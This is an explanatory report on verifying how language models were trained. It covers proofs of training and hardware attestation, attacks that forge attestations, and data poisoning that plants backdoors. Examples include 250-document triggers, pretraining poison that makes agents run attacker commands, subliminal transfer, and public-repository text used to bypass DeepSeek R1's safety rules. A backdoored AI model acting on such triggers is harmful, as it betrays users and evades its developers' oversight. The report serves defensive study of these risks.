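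Most of these figures are estimates. The slowdown from repeatable training is a measurement, but on a model with 7 billion weights and a single machine with eight GPUs. The speed of the zkVM and the cost of its special circuits are both assumptions. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model with GPU-style rounding, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their riskiest milestone. (At one point they write that nobody has proved a backward pass for even a million weights, but Kaizen did so for 10 million using fixed-point numbers.)

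Sampling also suits their purpose much better than it suits the detection of poisoning. A developer who wants to hide a large amount of extra training has to cheat on a large share of the steps. If the developer uses α times as much data as declared, Q random checks of the inputs detect this with probability

1 − α⁻^Q

If a model was trained on twice the declared data, seven checks give a 99% chance of detecting it. A poisoner may need only four bad steps. If a run like Open-1B's had four bad steps among its 80,957, the same formula would require about 93,000 checks, more than the number of steps in the run.

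The auditor could instead check only the inputs of every step, which takes little computation, but this would miss a trainer who commits to clean inputs and then changes the weights in a way that does not follow from them. To catch this, the auditor has to check the update itself. If the auditor fully checks ten of 100,000 steps, the chance of including any particular bad step is 1 in 10,000. As with replay, a 99% chance of catching at least one of four bad steps requires checking 68% of all steps, which would cost about $960 million here, almost ten times the training budget.

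Even $14,000 per step appears too low, because it assumes only 2,048 tokens. Each change to a weight is a sum over every token in the batch. With Open-1B's 4.7 million tokens per step, the same method would need more than 60 times as much work. The auditor could prove only part of the batch, but might then miss the poisoned part.

Despite these problems, the design may still work for checking how much computing power a developer used, but its low cost should not be taken as the cost of excluding a backdoor. *Beyond Training* (2026) judges that even proofs of a frontier model's answers, which need no backward pass, cost orders of magnitude too much for commercial use. None of the four companies it examined offered such proofs.

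### Proofs that leave out the training data

Some "proofs of training" do not cover the training data. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer proves how well the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove each update. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses test texts, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then runs the model on these texts and proves its score.

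The computation the proof requires does not depend on how long training lasted. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the calculation that the prototype covered took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues state that their proof differs from Garg and colleagues' and does not establish how the trainer obtained the weights.

Like an ordinary benchmark, such a proof would expose an edit or a backdoor only if the auditor's texts happened to include the altered fact or the trigger. The method is more useful when the auditor already suspects a particular document, because an unusually low loss on that document suggests that the model memorised it. This is not evidence about the rest of the data.

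Kaizen and VFT prove that a model was trained on committed data. VeriLoRA does so for individual updates, so a verifier also needs to check that each update starts from the result of the previous one.

The software also has to enforce the protocol's guarantees. Xia and colleagues found that their modified version of zkLLM still accepted a proof after they changed the weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. A similar bug in a proof of training could break the link between the data and the model even if the mathematics were sound.

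### Checking data that nobody can see

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer keep the training data secret, but that secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the data for poison. To rule out poison without revealing the data, the developer has to also prove something about its contents.

ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, does this in two stages. The developer first commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask questions about them, such as whether the dataset contains a document with a certain hash, and the developer proves that the answers are correct. But the auditor has to know what to ask, and asking about one poisoned document will not reveal a different one.

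VFT can prove that the trainer stayed within quotas for different kinds of data, which can limit how much comes from a risky source. In one test, medical examples could make up no more than 5% of each pass through the data. The proof does not show that the data is safe. It relies on the labels attached to the examples, so a poisoned example labelled as ordinary text would pass.

A more ambitious approach would be to run a poison detector on every document inside the proof. The published systems that Xia and colleagues reviewed take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token to prove a language model's calculations. Even at 0.02 seconds, scanning Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would take about 250 GPU-years. Gensyn's 48 GPUs would need more than five years, compared with 28 days for the training itself. A much smaller detector would need less computation but might be easier to fool.

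Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would therefore run a public classifier on a random sample of the data. This could put an upper limit on the percentage of unwanted documents, but it would often miss a small amount of poison. If 250 of Open-1B's 332 million documents were poisoned, a sample of a million documents would contain at least one of them only 53% of the time, and the classifier would still have to recognise it. An attacker could also test documents against the public classifier beforehand and use only those it fails to flag.

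Developers may also want to keep the training procedure secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally reveal it, although it is often a trade secret. The frontier-scale design would reveal only a hash of the procedure. Hiding the procedure may protect a developer's ideas, but it could also hide malicious instructions, and the proof would only confirm that the trainer had followed them.

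A developer that keeps its data and training procedure secret from the public could still let a trusted inspector read them under a confidentiality agreement. The inspector would recompute the hashes and search for poison by ordinary methods, which take far less computation than running a detector inside a proof. Everyone else could then use the proof of training to verify that the model came from the data and procedure the inspector had examined.

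## Hardware that attests to a training run

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check a training run without trusting the trainer's machine, but producing one takes thousands of times as long as the training it covers. Trusting one chip in that machine takes much less computation. The chip records hashes of the software, the data and the finished weights, and signs them with a key that the trainer cannot read. This signed statement about which software and inputs a machine used is called an attestation. It is stronger evidence than the trainer's own signature, because the trainer does not hold the key.

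Attestation also avoids two problems with replay. It requires no repeated training, so hardware noise does not matter. The measured software performs every update, so the verifier does not have to rely on random checks to catch a bad one. But the evidence is only as trustworthy as the chip and the software it measures.

### Measuring a machine with a TPM

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component. Aguirre and Millet note that most servers already have one on their motherboards. Its Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs) each hold one hash. When the machine starts, the firmware hashes the boot loader before running it, the boot loader hashes the operating system, and so on. Each hash, called a measurement, goes into a register.

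Software cannot simply write a value into a register. As a Stack Exchange answer on TPMs explains, the only way to add data is to "extend" the register, which hashes the new measurement together with the value already there:

new value = H(measurement, old value)

For a register that starts at zero and records three components, this gives

r₁ = H(firmware, 0)

r₂ = H(boot loader, r₁)

r₃ = H(operating system, r₂)

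where each name stands for the hash of that component. If someone has tampered with the boot loader, r₂ and r₃ are both wrong. The tampered software cannot repair the register later, because it would have to find a measurement that turns the wrong value into the right one, and nobody can feasibly do that. Restarting the machine clears the register but also starts the measuring again. On some platforms, software can clear certain registers without a restart, so those registers are unsuitable for this purpose.

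The TPM can then sign the register values with its attestation key, which produces a "quote". According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, this key derives from a tamper-proof key inside the TPM, so third parties cannot forge a quote. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with those a clean copy of the software would give.

### AICert, from configuration file to certificate

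AICert applies this method to fine-tuning. Mithril Security released it in 2024 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. The developer writes a configuration file for Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program, and starts the run with a single command. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* gives the steps that follow:

1. AICert starts a virtual machine from a fixed system image, and the TPM records the boot measurements.
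2. AICert hashes the certificate of its own server program and adds the hash to PCR 15.
3. It downloads the base model and the other inputs named in the configuration file, hashes them and adds the hashes to PCR 14.
4. It packages the inputs in a container and runs Axolotl.
5. It hashes the finished weights and adds the result to PCR 8.
6. It requests a quote of all the registers and turns it into a certificate.

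The inputs go into their register before training starts, so the developer cannot substitute a better-looking dataset afterwards. The weights go into the record only at the end, and the intermediate checkpoints are never recorded. The link between data and weights therefore holds only if the measured software trained on those inputs and did nothing else.

A user who receives the certificate runs a verification function from AICert's Python library. It checks that the quote came from a genuine TPM and that the boot measurements match the published system image. The function has no way of knowing which dataset or weights to expect, so the user has to compare those hashes by hand. For this, Mithril Security specifies SHA-256 hashes for code from GitHub and SHA-1 hashes for other input files. SHA-1 is a poor choice for training data, since researchers produced two different files with the same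 SHA-1 hash in 2017. A developer who prepared such a pair could publish one file and train on the other. (The documentation may have the two functions the wrong way round, as GitHub normally identifies code by SHA-1.)

The certificate also records how much computation the run used. The training software counts this itself, so the figure is reliable only if the software is.

Aguirre and Millet say that AICert works only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with data publicly available online. They also say that no third party has audited it, nobody has tested how robust it is, and it does not detect poisoned models or datasets. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* adds that the tool is still under development and that nobody should use it in production.

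The restriction to public data lets anyone download the files and check their hashes. The restriction to fine-tuning is a more serious limitation. AICert records the hash of the base model but not how the model was made, so a developer could fine-tune a copy of PoisonGPT and receive a valid certificate. Users would have to recognise the hash to notice the problem.

Mithril Security also claims more than the certificate can support. *Welcome to AICert!* says the certificate can be used to prove that a model was not trained on copyrighted or biased data. The same document later says, correctly, that someone else has to inspect the data and code, because the certificate only identifies which files to inspect.

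### Who runs the virtual TPM

AICert relies on virtual TPMs, according to Millet in *AICert v1.0*. A virtual TPM is software that does the job of a TPM chip for one virtual machine. As Ubuntu explains, cloud providers often run it within their own infrastructure, which protects it from the customer but not from the provider. Mithril Security therefore treats the cloud provider as trusted.

Relying on a virtual TPM is acceptable if the suspect is a small company that rents a machine from Microsoft, but it is no use if the suspect owns the data centre, since the owner could alter the virtual TPM and make it sign anything.

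Azure also offers confidential virtual machines, where the virtual TPM runs in memory that the processor encrypts. Microsoft says this isolates the virtual TPM from the host, and that the processor measures the virtual TPM so a customer can check it too. Aguirre and Millet planned to connect AICert to Azure's confidential GPUs next.

### Enclaves and confidential GPUs

A TPM records what a machine loaded but does little to protect the software afterwards. Someone who controls the machine could change the weights in memory after the measurements are complete. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys unavailable to the rest of the machine, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software it loaded. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes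 this as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode extends the protection to GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and that the GPU provides its own attestation report. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted connection only after the attestation checks succeed.

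*Laminator* (2024) introduced a software framework that uses SGX to produce hardware attestations about models and datasets. It was designed for small classifiers that run on an ordinary processor. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, using a TDX virtual machine and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

Their main difficulty was the size of the data. A large dataset does not fit in protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the host controls, and the host could change a document after the enclave has hashed it but before training uses it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, and a running hash like a TPM register's would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M instead uses a multiset hash, which turns each record into a large number and multiplies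 the numbers together:

MSH = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here dᵢ is record i, h is the function that produces the numbers, and "mod q" means the remainder after division by a large prime q. Suppose q is 101 and three records give 3, 5 and 7. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 4, and the order in which the program reads the records doesn't change this. If the host replaces the second record with one that gives 9, the product is 189 and the remainder is 88. Including each record's position stops the host from supplying record 7 when the program requests record 3.

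The resulting hash differs from an ordinary hash of the same dataset, so a verifier cannot compare it directly with an ordinary hash that the developer published earlier. PAL\*M solves this with a separate attested step that computes both hashes from the same data and signs them together.

After training, the enclave puts the hashes of the data, settings, model design and finished weights into a report, along with the GPU's attestation. The report also includes a challenge from whoever requested the run, which prevents someone from passing off an old report as new. The processor adds its measurement of the enclave's software, and a separate Intel component signs the whole report.

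PAL\*M's measurements slow training only slightly. Training a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model on BookCorpus, a large collection of novels, took 425 minutes with the multiset hash and 401 without it, an increase of about 6%. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, an ordinary hash was enough and the increase was about 0.01%. For LoRA fine-tuning of models with 4 to 8 billion weights, the increase was at most 2.3%. Producing the attestation took about a second.

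The multiset hash takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record regardless of model size, so its share of the total time shrinks as models grow. Hashing Open-1B's 332 million documents would take one processor core about nine days. Many cores could divide the work, because their separate products can be multiplied together at the end. The baseline in these tests was a machine with confidential computing already switched on, so the figures leave out the time that confidential computing itself adds.

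Trainers with older GPUs have a weaker option. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training a large model entirely inside a processor's enclave is often impractical. It proposes keeping the weights and the update rule in the enclave, sending the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU, and repeating a random sample of those calculations inside the enclave. Because only a sample is repeated, the odds of catching a few bad steps are again poor.

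### Training on many GPUs

GPUs that train a model together must combine their gradients at every update. A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring. Each GPU passes part of its gradient to the next, which adds its own part and passes on the total. The finished totals then go around the ring so that every GPU receives them. With n GPUs this takes 2(n − 1) steps, so four GPUs need 6 steps and eight need 14. In confidential mode, the sender must encrypt every message, and the receiver must decrypt it and check that nobody has altered it.

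Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that confidential mode on four GPUs made an update take 8.68 times as long on average across their tests, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Training software normally sends gradients between GPUs in many small pieces while the calculation is still running, and every piece adds encryption work. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times, which is still far too much for a large run.

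The results for newer hardware are much better. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, trained two models with just over 40 billion weights on eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs and measured an overhead of 10% to 13%. The whole overhead came from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs, and their calculations were hardly affected. The two studies used different models and training software, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the chips. An overhead of this size would have added about three or four days to Open-1B's 27.8 days of training, whereas making its training exactly repeatable slowed it about fivefold.

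Open-1B was trained on six machines, but the B200 tests used only one. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. They also left out attestation time and assumed the hardware was secure.

Attesting a run on several machines raises a problem besides speed. Each machine can sign a hash of its own share of the data, and PAL\*M's multiset hashes can be multiplied to cover the whole dataset, but the verifier also needs evidence that the attested machines accepted gradients only from each other. If five machines are attested and a sixth is not, the sixth could train on undeclared data and send the resulting gradients to the other five, whose records of their own inputs would still be correct. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work, as does *Atlas* (2025), another framework for recording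 how a model was made. This is the biggest technical gap in the approach because large models are trained on many machines.

### Trusting the measured software

An attestation identifies a program only by its hash, so someone still has to read the program to establish that it trains only on the measured inputs. If it can fetch other files over the network, the list of data may be incomplete even though the attestation is genuine. AICert's fixed system image helps because one careful audit could serve every user, but nobody has done that audit yet.

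Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that attestations such as PAL\*M's cover only the enclave's starting state and the hashes that its software reports. After the processor has measured the software, someone who exploits a bug in a library such as PyTorch could change the weights inside the enclave without changing the signed measurement.

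EVOLVE inserts a check before nearly every write to memory. If any code outside the requested operation tries to change the output, a flag in the signed report switches from 1 to 0. The checks made requests take 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. These tests covered models answering requests. Training a language model takes much more computation, most of it on GPUs, so it is unknown how much a similar check would slow training.

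### Trusting the chip and its owner

According to Duddu in *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, attestation still assumes that the hardware manufacturer is the root of trust and that the attestation keys have not leaked. Outsiders can do little to check whether the manufacturer deserves that trust. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only the GPU's kernel module is open source in Nvidia's system, and the researchers had to make informed guesses about how some of the other parts work. A government that distrusts the United States may also be unwilling to rely on keys controlled by Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

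Enclaves are meant to remove the need to trust the cloud operator, but they have sometimes failed to do so. Tom's Hardware reported on a flaw, presented in 2026, that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's attestation reports without physical access to the hardware.

Physical access makes the problem worse. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device attached to a server's memory to defeat the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that it also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's attestation. The attacker also has to control the operating system, but the equipment is cheap. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used the method in a real attack.

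Both processor makers said their products are not meant to resist such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research did not change its earlier position on physical attacks. The researchers suggested software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. The makers do sometimes fix flaws outside their stated limits. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD reported issuing fixes in December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access.

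Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against, but their makers do not promise that much. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers or other customers. It is much less reasonable for verifying training, because the trainer is the one under suspicion, and a large AI developer may own the servers, employ the people who maintain them and have months to work on them in private. PAL\*M also excludes physical attacks, so its requirement that a malicious prover cannot generate false attestations holds only for a prover without physical access to the hardware.

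### Cheap evidence that depends on a secret

Attestation has far less overhead than cryptographic proof. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for zero-knowledge proofs of even logistic regression, and VeriLoRA's overhead for LoRA updates was higher still. Confidential training on eight GPUs has an overhead of 10% to 13%, plus a few per cent for hashing the data.

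The two methods also fail differently. Some zero-knowledge systems need a one-time setup, and anyone who keeps the secret numbers used in it can forge proofs. Other systems have no such secret, so a verifier can insist on one of those. An attestation always depends on a private key, and anyone who extracts one can sign a certificate linking any dataset to any weights without training anything inside the enclave. The signature is valid, so the certificate looks the same as an honest one. The hardware maker can revoke a key once it learns that it was stolen, but a trainer who extracted the key from their own server has a strong incentive to hide the theft. If the theft is discovered, every certificate signed with that key becomes doubtful.

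Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar view about chips that report their own location. They regard protecting the private key as the main security issue and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. One proposal is an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. They also suggest that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

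The simplest precaution is to put the hardware somewhere the trainer cannot reach, such as a data centre run by a company with no stake in the model. A verifier could also ask for checkpoints and replay a few randomly chosen segments elsewhere. This would probably expose a certificate for a run that never took place, but it would usually miss a certificate that concealed four bad steps.

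## What the link stops, and the poison that stays in declared data

How much poisoning the link stops depends on where the poison enters, even when the evidence for the link is sound. This holds whether the evidence comes from replay, a training certificate, a cryptographic proof or a chip. If someone adds undeclared poison during training, the declared data no longer accounts for the weights. If someone edits the finished weights, they no longer match the certificate. But if the poison is already in the declared data, the model passes every check, because it did train on that data.

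### Undeclared data and edited weights

If a trainer adds undeclared documents to a batch, the resulting update does not follow from the declared batch. A proof that covers every update rules this out, while random checks catch it with a probability that depends on how many updates the poison affected. The link also breaks if the trainer leaves out declared data, for example by listing examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests and then not training on them.

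If a recorded batch matches nothing in the declared data, the verifier learns only that the trainer used undeclared data. That data could be examples that plant a backdoor, benchmark questions, or a file that somebody forgot to list. The verifier can reject the model or ask for the missing documents. The trainer can't hand over a harmless substitute, because it wouldn't match the recorded hash.

In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from secret changes, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give direct tampering with weights a lower priority than poisoned data because they think such tampering is fairly easy to detect. But their examples are crude. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the loss jump. Neither sign would have exposed PoisonGPT, whose benchmark score hardly changed. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model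 separately and replaces the real one with it, and they recommend signing checkpoints and comparing hashes to prevent this.

Comparing hashes works as long as the publisher is honest. A data-to-weights link also works against a dishonest publisher, who can sign an edited file but cannot show a training step that produced it. Publishers sometimes change a finished model for innocent reasons, such as compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. The compressed weights also fail the comparison, so the publisher has to declare the compression as a further step that others can repeat.

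A trainer who wants a poisoned model can get around the link by declaring the poisoned documents as training data. An extra 250 documents would hardly stand out among Open-1B's 332 million. Declaring them is riskier than hiding them, because they stay on record for anyone with access to the data. But the protection then depends on how well the data is inspected, and inspectors may have to find very little poison in a great deal of text.

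### How little poison a dataset needs

The best evidence on the quantity of poison comes from the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for making good use of a fixed amount of computing power, and the others got half or twice as much. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

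The effect was measured by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 by the end of training for every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents.

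The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. This was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest model. All of them would fit in one batch of about 490,000 tokens from Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, or in less than a tenth of an Open-1B batch. Putting them all in one batch would probably not plant the backdoor, though, because tightly packed poison needs more documents to work.

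Starting from a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned text in a batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). The total number of poisoned examples mattered far more than either. In fine-tuning, the attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly. Poison placed at the end worked about as well if there was enough of it and the learning rate stayed constant, but it had little effect if the learning rate had shrunk by then.

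A certified seed stops the trainer from choosing the order of the training data, but it does not weaken poison in declared data. The random order spreads the poison evenly through training, which suits an attacker who planted it on the web.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German in over 80% of cases, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

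These are simple backdoors. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

A small poisoning percentage can also make an attack look more impressive than it is. The 48 recordings that Dahme relabelled were 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks in the training set, so it is not very surprising that the classifier stopped recognising trucks. Dahme's more useful result is that overall accuracy can hide such a failure, because getting every member of a class wrong lowers it by at most the class's share of the examples, which is about 3% for trucks. A separate score for trucks would have exposed the problem, but testers can't use this remedy for a backdoor whose trigger they don't know.

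### Backdoors that survive later training

After training a language model on web text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Poison in the web text would matter much less if this later training removed its effects.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn it into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose.

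When 0.1% of the web text was poisoned and the trigger was ordinary text, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The two smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was an unusual string, the largest model did so on only 10.5%. The later training barely weakened the ordinary-text backdoor, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

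However, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues used. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the success rate with the unusual string fell from 20% to 1.4% of prompts, still counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with roughly that much text. The 1.4% figure is very uncertain, because it comes from a single run and another run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%. An attacker with many chances might still find such a backdoor useful, but the result gives reason to doubt that 250 documents are enough for every kind of misbehaviour.

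Researchers also disagree about how model size affects poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' tests, larger models were easier to poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how poison in public discussions made models favour one answer over another. With 0.1% poison, a model with 65 million weights chose the favoured answer 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean one. After instruction training, the difference fell to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15% of the effect. The two studies planted different behaviours and used different later training, so neither is a reliable guide to much larger models.

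At least one person seems to have poisoned a major model through public data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later helped users get past the model's safety rules. Even a perfect certificate for R1 would have listed those repositories without flagging the poisoned text.

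### What a filter would have to achieve

The usual defence is to filter the data before training. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter would have to be for a model with 5 trillion weights. At 20 tokens per weight, its training data comes to 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens, would plant a backdoor. If the filter catches a fraction r of the poison, the attacker has to plant

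287,500 / (1 − r)

tokens for enough of them to get through.

| Poison caught by the filter | Documents the attacker needs | Poisoned tokens | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.875 billion | 0.0029% |

Banerjee and Aarne give the middle two cases and conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to compromise a model. Their figure for document length is too low, but correcting it hardly changes the argument. With the average of 1,680 tokens that Souly and colleagues report, an attacker facing a 99.9% filter would need 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the data.

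The other assumptions matter more. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model about 385 times as large as the largest one tested, and that every poisoned document has the same small chance of getting past the filter. An attacker who can test drafts against the filter would get a much larger share past it. One who writes 250,000 variations on a theme might get a smaller share through, because the repetition makes the documents easier to detect.

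The filter also achieves more than one might think from the tiny percentages. It raises the number of documents an attacker needs from 250 to 250,000, all on sites that the developer happens to collect. A government could probably manage this, but one person could no longer do it in a weekend.

The filter would also catch 249,750 of those documents, but that might not expose the attack. Banerjee and Aarne assume that the filter never removes clean text, which they admit is unrealistic. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean text, the rejected text would include 100 billion clean tokens, too many for anyone to read, and only about one rejected token in 350 would be poison.

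Hu and colleagues also conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. The version of their attack written in ordinary prose was both harder to filter and more effective than the version that imitated conversations with an AI agent.

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write text that gets past it. Secrecy conflicts with a full public training record, which would include the filtering code so that auditors can rerun it. A developer could publish only a hash of the code and show the code itself to a trusted inspector. The hash would also help reveal whether someone had tampered with the filter.

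### Data that looks harmless

Filtering relies on poisoned text differing from clean text in some way that a filter can recognise. Subliminal learning is a reason to doubt this. It happens when a "teacher" model with some trait writes data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that data picks up the trait. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which strings of random numbers gave a student model a liking for owls.

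One hypothesis is that a model's preferences are connected to its choice of apparently unrelated tokens. A teacher with a preference for owls would then generate slightly different numbers, and a student built on the same base model would share that connection, so it would pick up the preference by training on the numbers. This fits the finding that the effect almost disappeared when a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o, which has a different base model.

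Draganov and colleagues found that some poisoned data looks harmless even to a defender who knows exactly what the attacker is trying to do. Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, the effect also passed between different families of models. But their main datasets were fine-tuning sets made up entirely of poisoned examples. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, so a few would probably achieve nothing in a huge collection of web text. The danger is greater when a developer gets a whole fine-tuning dataset from one untrustworthy source. Audits of the finished model sometimes exposed the attack, but they worked less well when the attack depended on a trigger.

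If the text shows no sign of poisoning, a defender has to consider where it came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic (AI-written) data, and being especially careful with data from the model that the developer is training. Since Phantom Transfer works across model families, the record should also cover every other model that wrote data.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note whose author calls it rough, also warns that an insider with access to the unfinished model might be able to tailor innocent-looking data to it. The note suggests accepting data created partway through training only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin.

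A data-to-weights link makes these records more useful. If a record identifies the teacher by the hash of its weights, and the teacher has its own certificate, an investigator can find out what the teacher trained on. If the teacher is later found to be compromised, the developer can list every dataset the teacher contributed to and every model trained on those datasets.

However, the record of who wrote the data is only a claim unless the machine that generated the text attested to it or the developer can prove it in some other way. For now, the verifiable record would often end at the first commercial model, because none of the four companies covered by *Beyond Training* offered proofs of their models' answers.

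### A fixed dataset to search

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then examine the data and the model with any available method, including those invented after the attacker wrote the text.

This advantage depends on the data staying the same. A commitment prevents a developer from quietly deleting an embarrassing document, or an intruder from quietly deleting the evidence. Because the link ties the data to the model, a search of the data that finds nothing counts as evidence about the model.

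Someone has to keep the data as well as the hash, because nobody can search a hash. This is practical because, at four bytes per token, Open-1B's 400 billion tokens take up 1.6 terabytes, a thousandth of the space needed to save the model's full state at every step.

Suppose users discover that a strange phrase makes a model misbehave. An investigator can search the dataset for the phrase, find that the documents containing it all came from a few websites, and check everything else from those sites. This is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the web address and collection time of each document. They also want a log of every change to the data, which would show whether the phrase was on the original page or was added during processing.

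The search is harder if the trigger is ordinary text, since it may appear in many harmless documents. It is harder still if the investigator knows only the misbehaviour. Banerjee and Aarne list finding the data responsible for a known misbehaviour as an open problem, but they think it may be easier than catching every kind of poison in advance, because there may be relatively few catastrophic behaviours to look for. If the poison resembles that in Phantom Transfer, reading the documents may not reveal it.

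Saved checkpoints can narrow the search, because the investigator can test each one for the misbehaviour. But the poison may have entered long before the first checkpoint that fails. Anthropic's graphs show that the models with 7 and 13 billion weights showed no sign of the backdoor until they had seen at least 100 poisoned documents. If 250 such documents were spread evenly across the run, checkpoints from the first 40% of training would pass the test.

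### Tracing a behaviour and removing its cause

Data attribution means tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples. One natural definition asks what would have happened without them. Let P(D) be the weights that training produces from dataset D, and let b measure how often a model misbehaves. The influence of document d is then

influence of d = b( P(D) ) − b( P(D without d) )

Calculating this exactly for every document in Open-1B's dataset would take more than 332 million training runs, so any practical method has to estimate it. Banerjee and Aarne list attribution among the data-auditing methods they consider significantly underdeveloped.

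Souly and colleagues' results point to a further problem. If a dataset contains 500 poisoned documents and 250 are enough to cause a backdoor, each document has an influence close to zero, because removing it alone makes almost no difference. An investigator therefore has to test groups of suspicious documents, such as everything from one website.

With exact replay, the investigator can restart training from a saved checkpoint and run it twice, with and without the suspicious documents, and hardware noise won't contribute to the difference between the two models. Removing any group of documents will change the weights somewhat, so the investigator should also try removing an equally large group of innocent ones.

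Once the developer has found the poison, the most reliable remedy is to remove it and train again. Restarting from a checkpoint that predates the poison saves little training if the poisoned documents were spread throughout the run. If 250 poisoned documents were placed at random in a run of 80,957 steps, the first would appear at around step 320 on average, so the developer would have to repeat more than 99% of the run.

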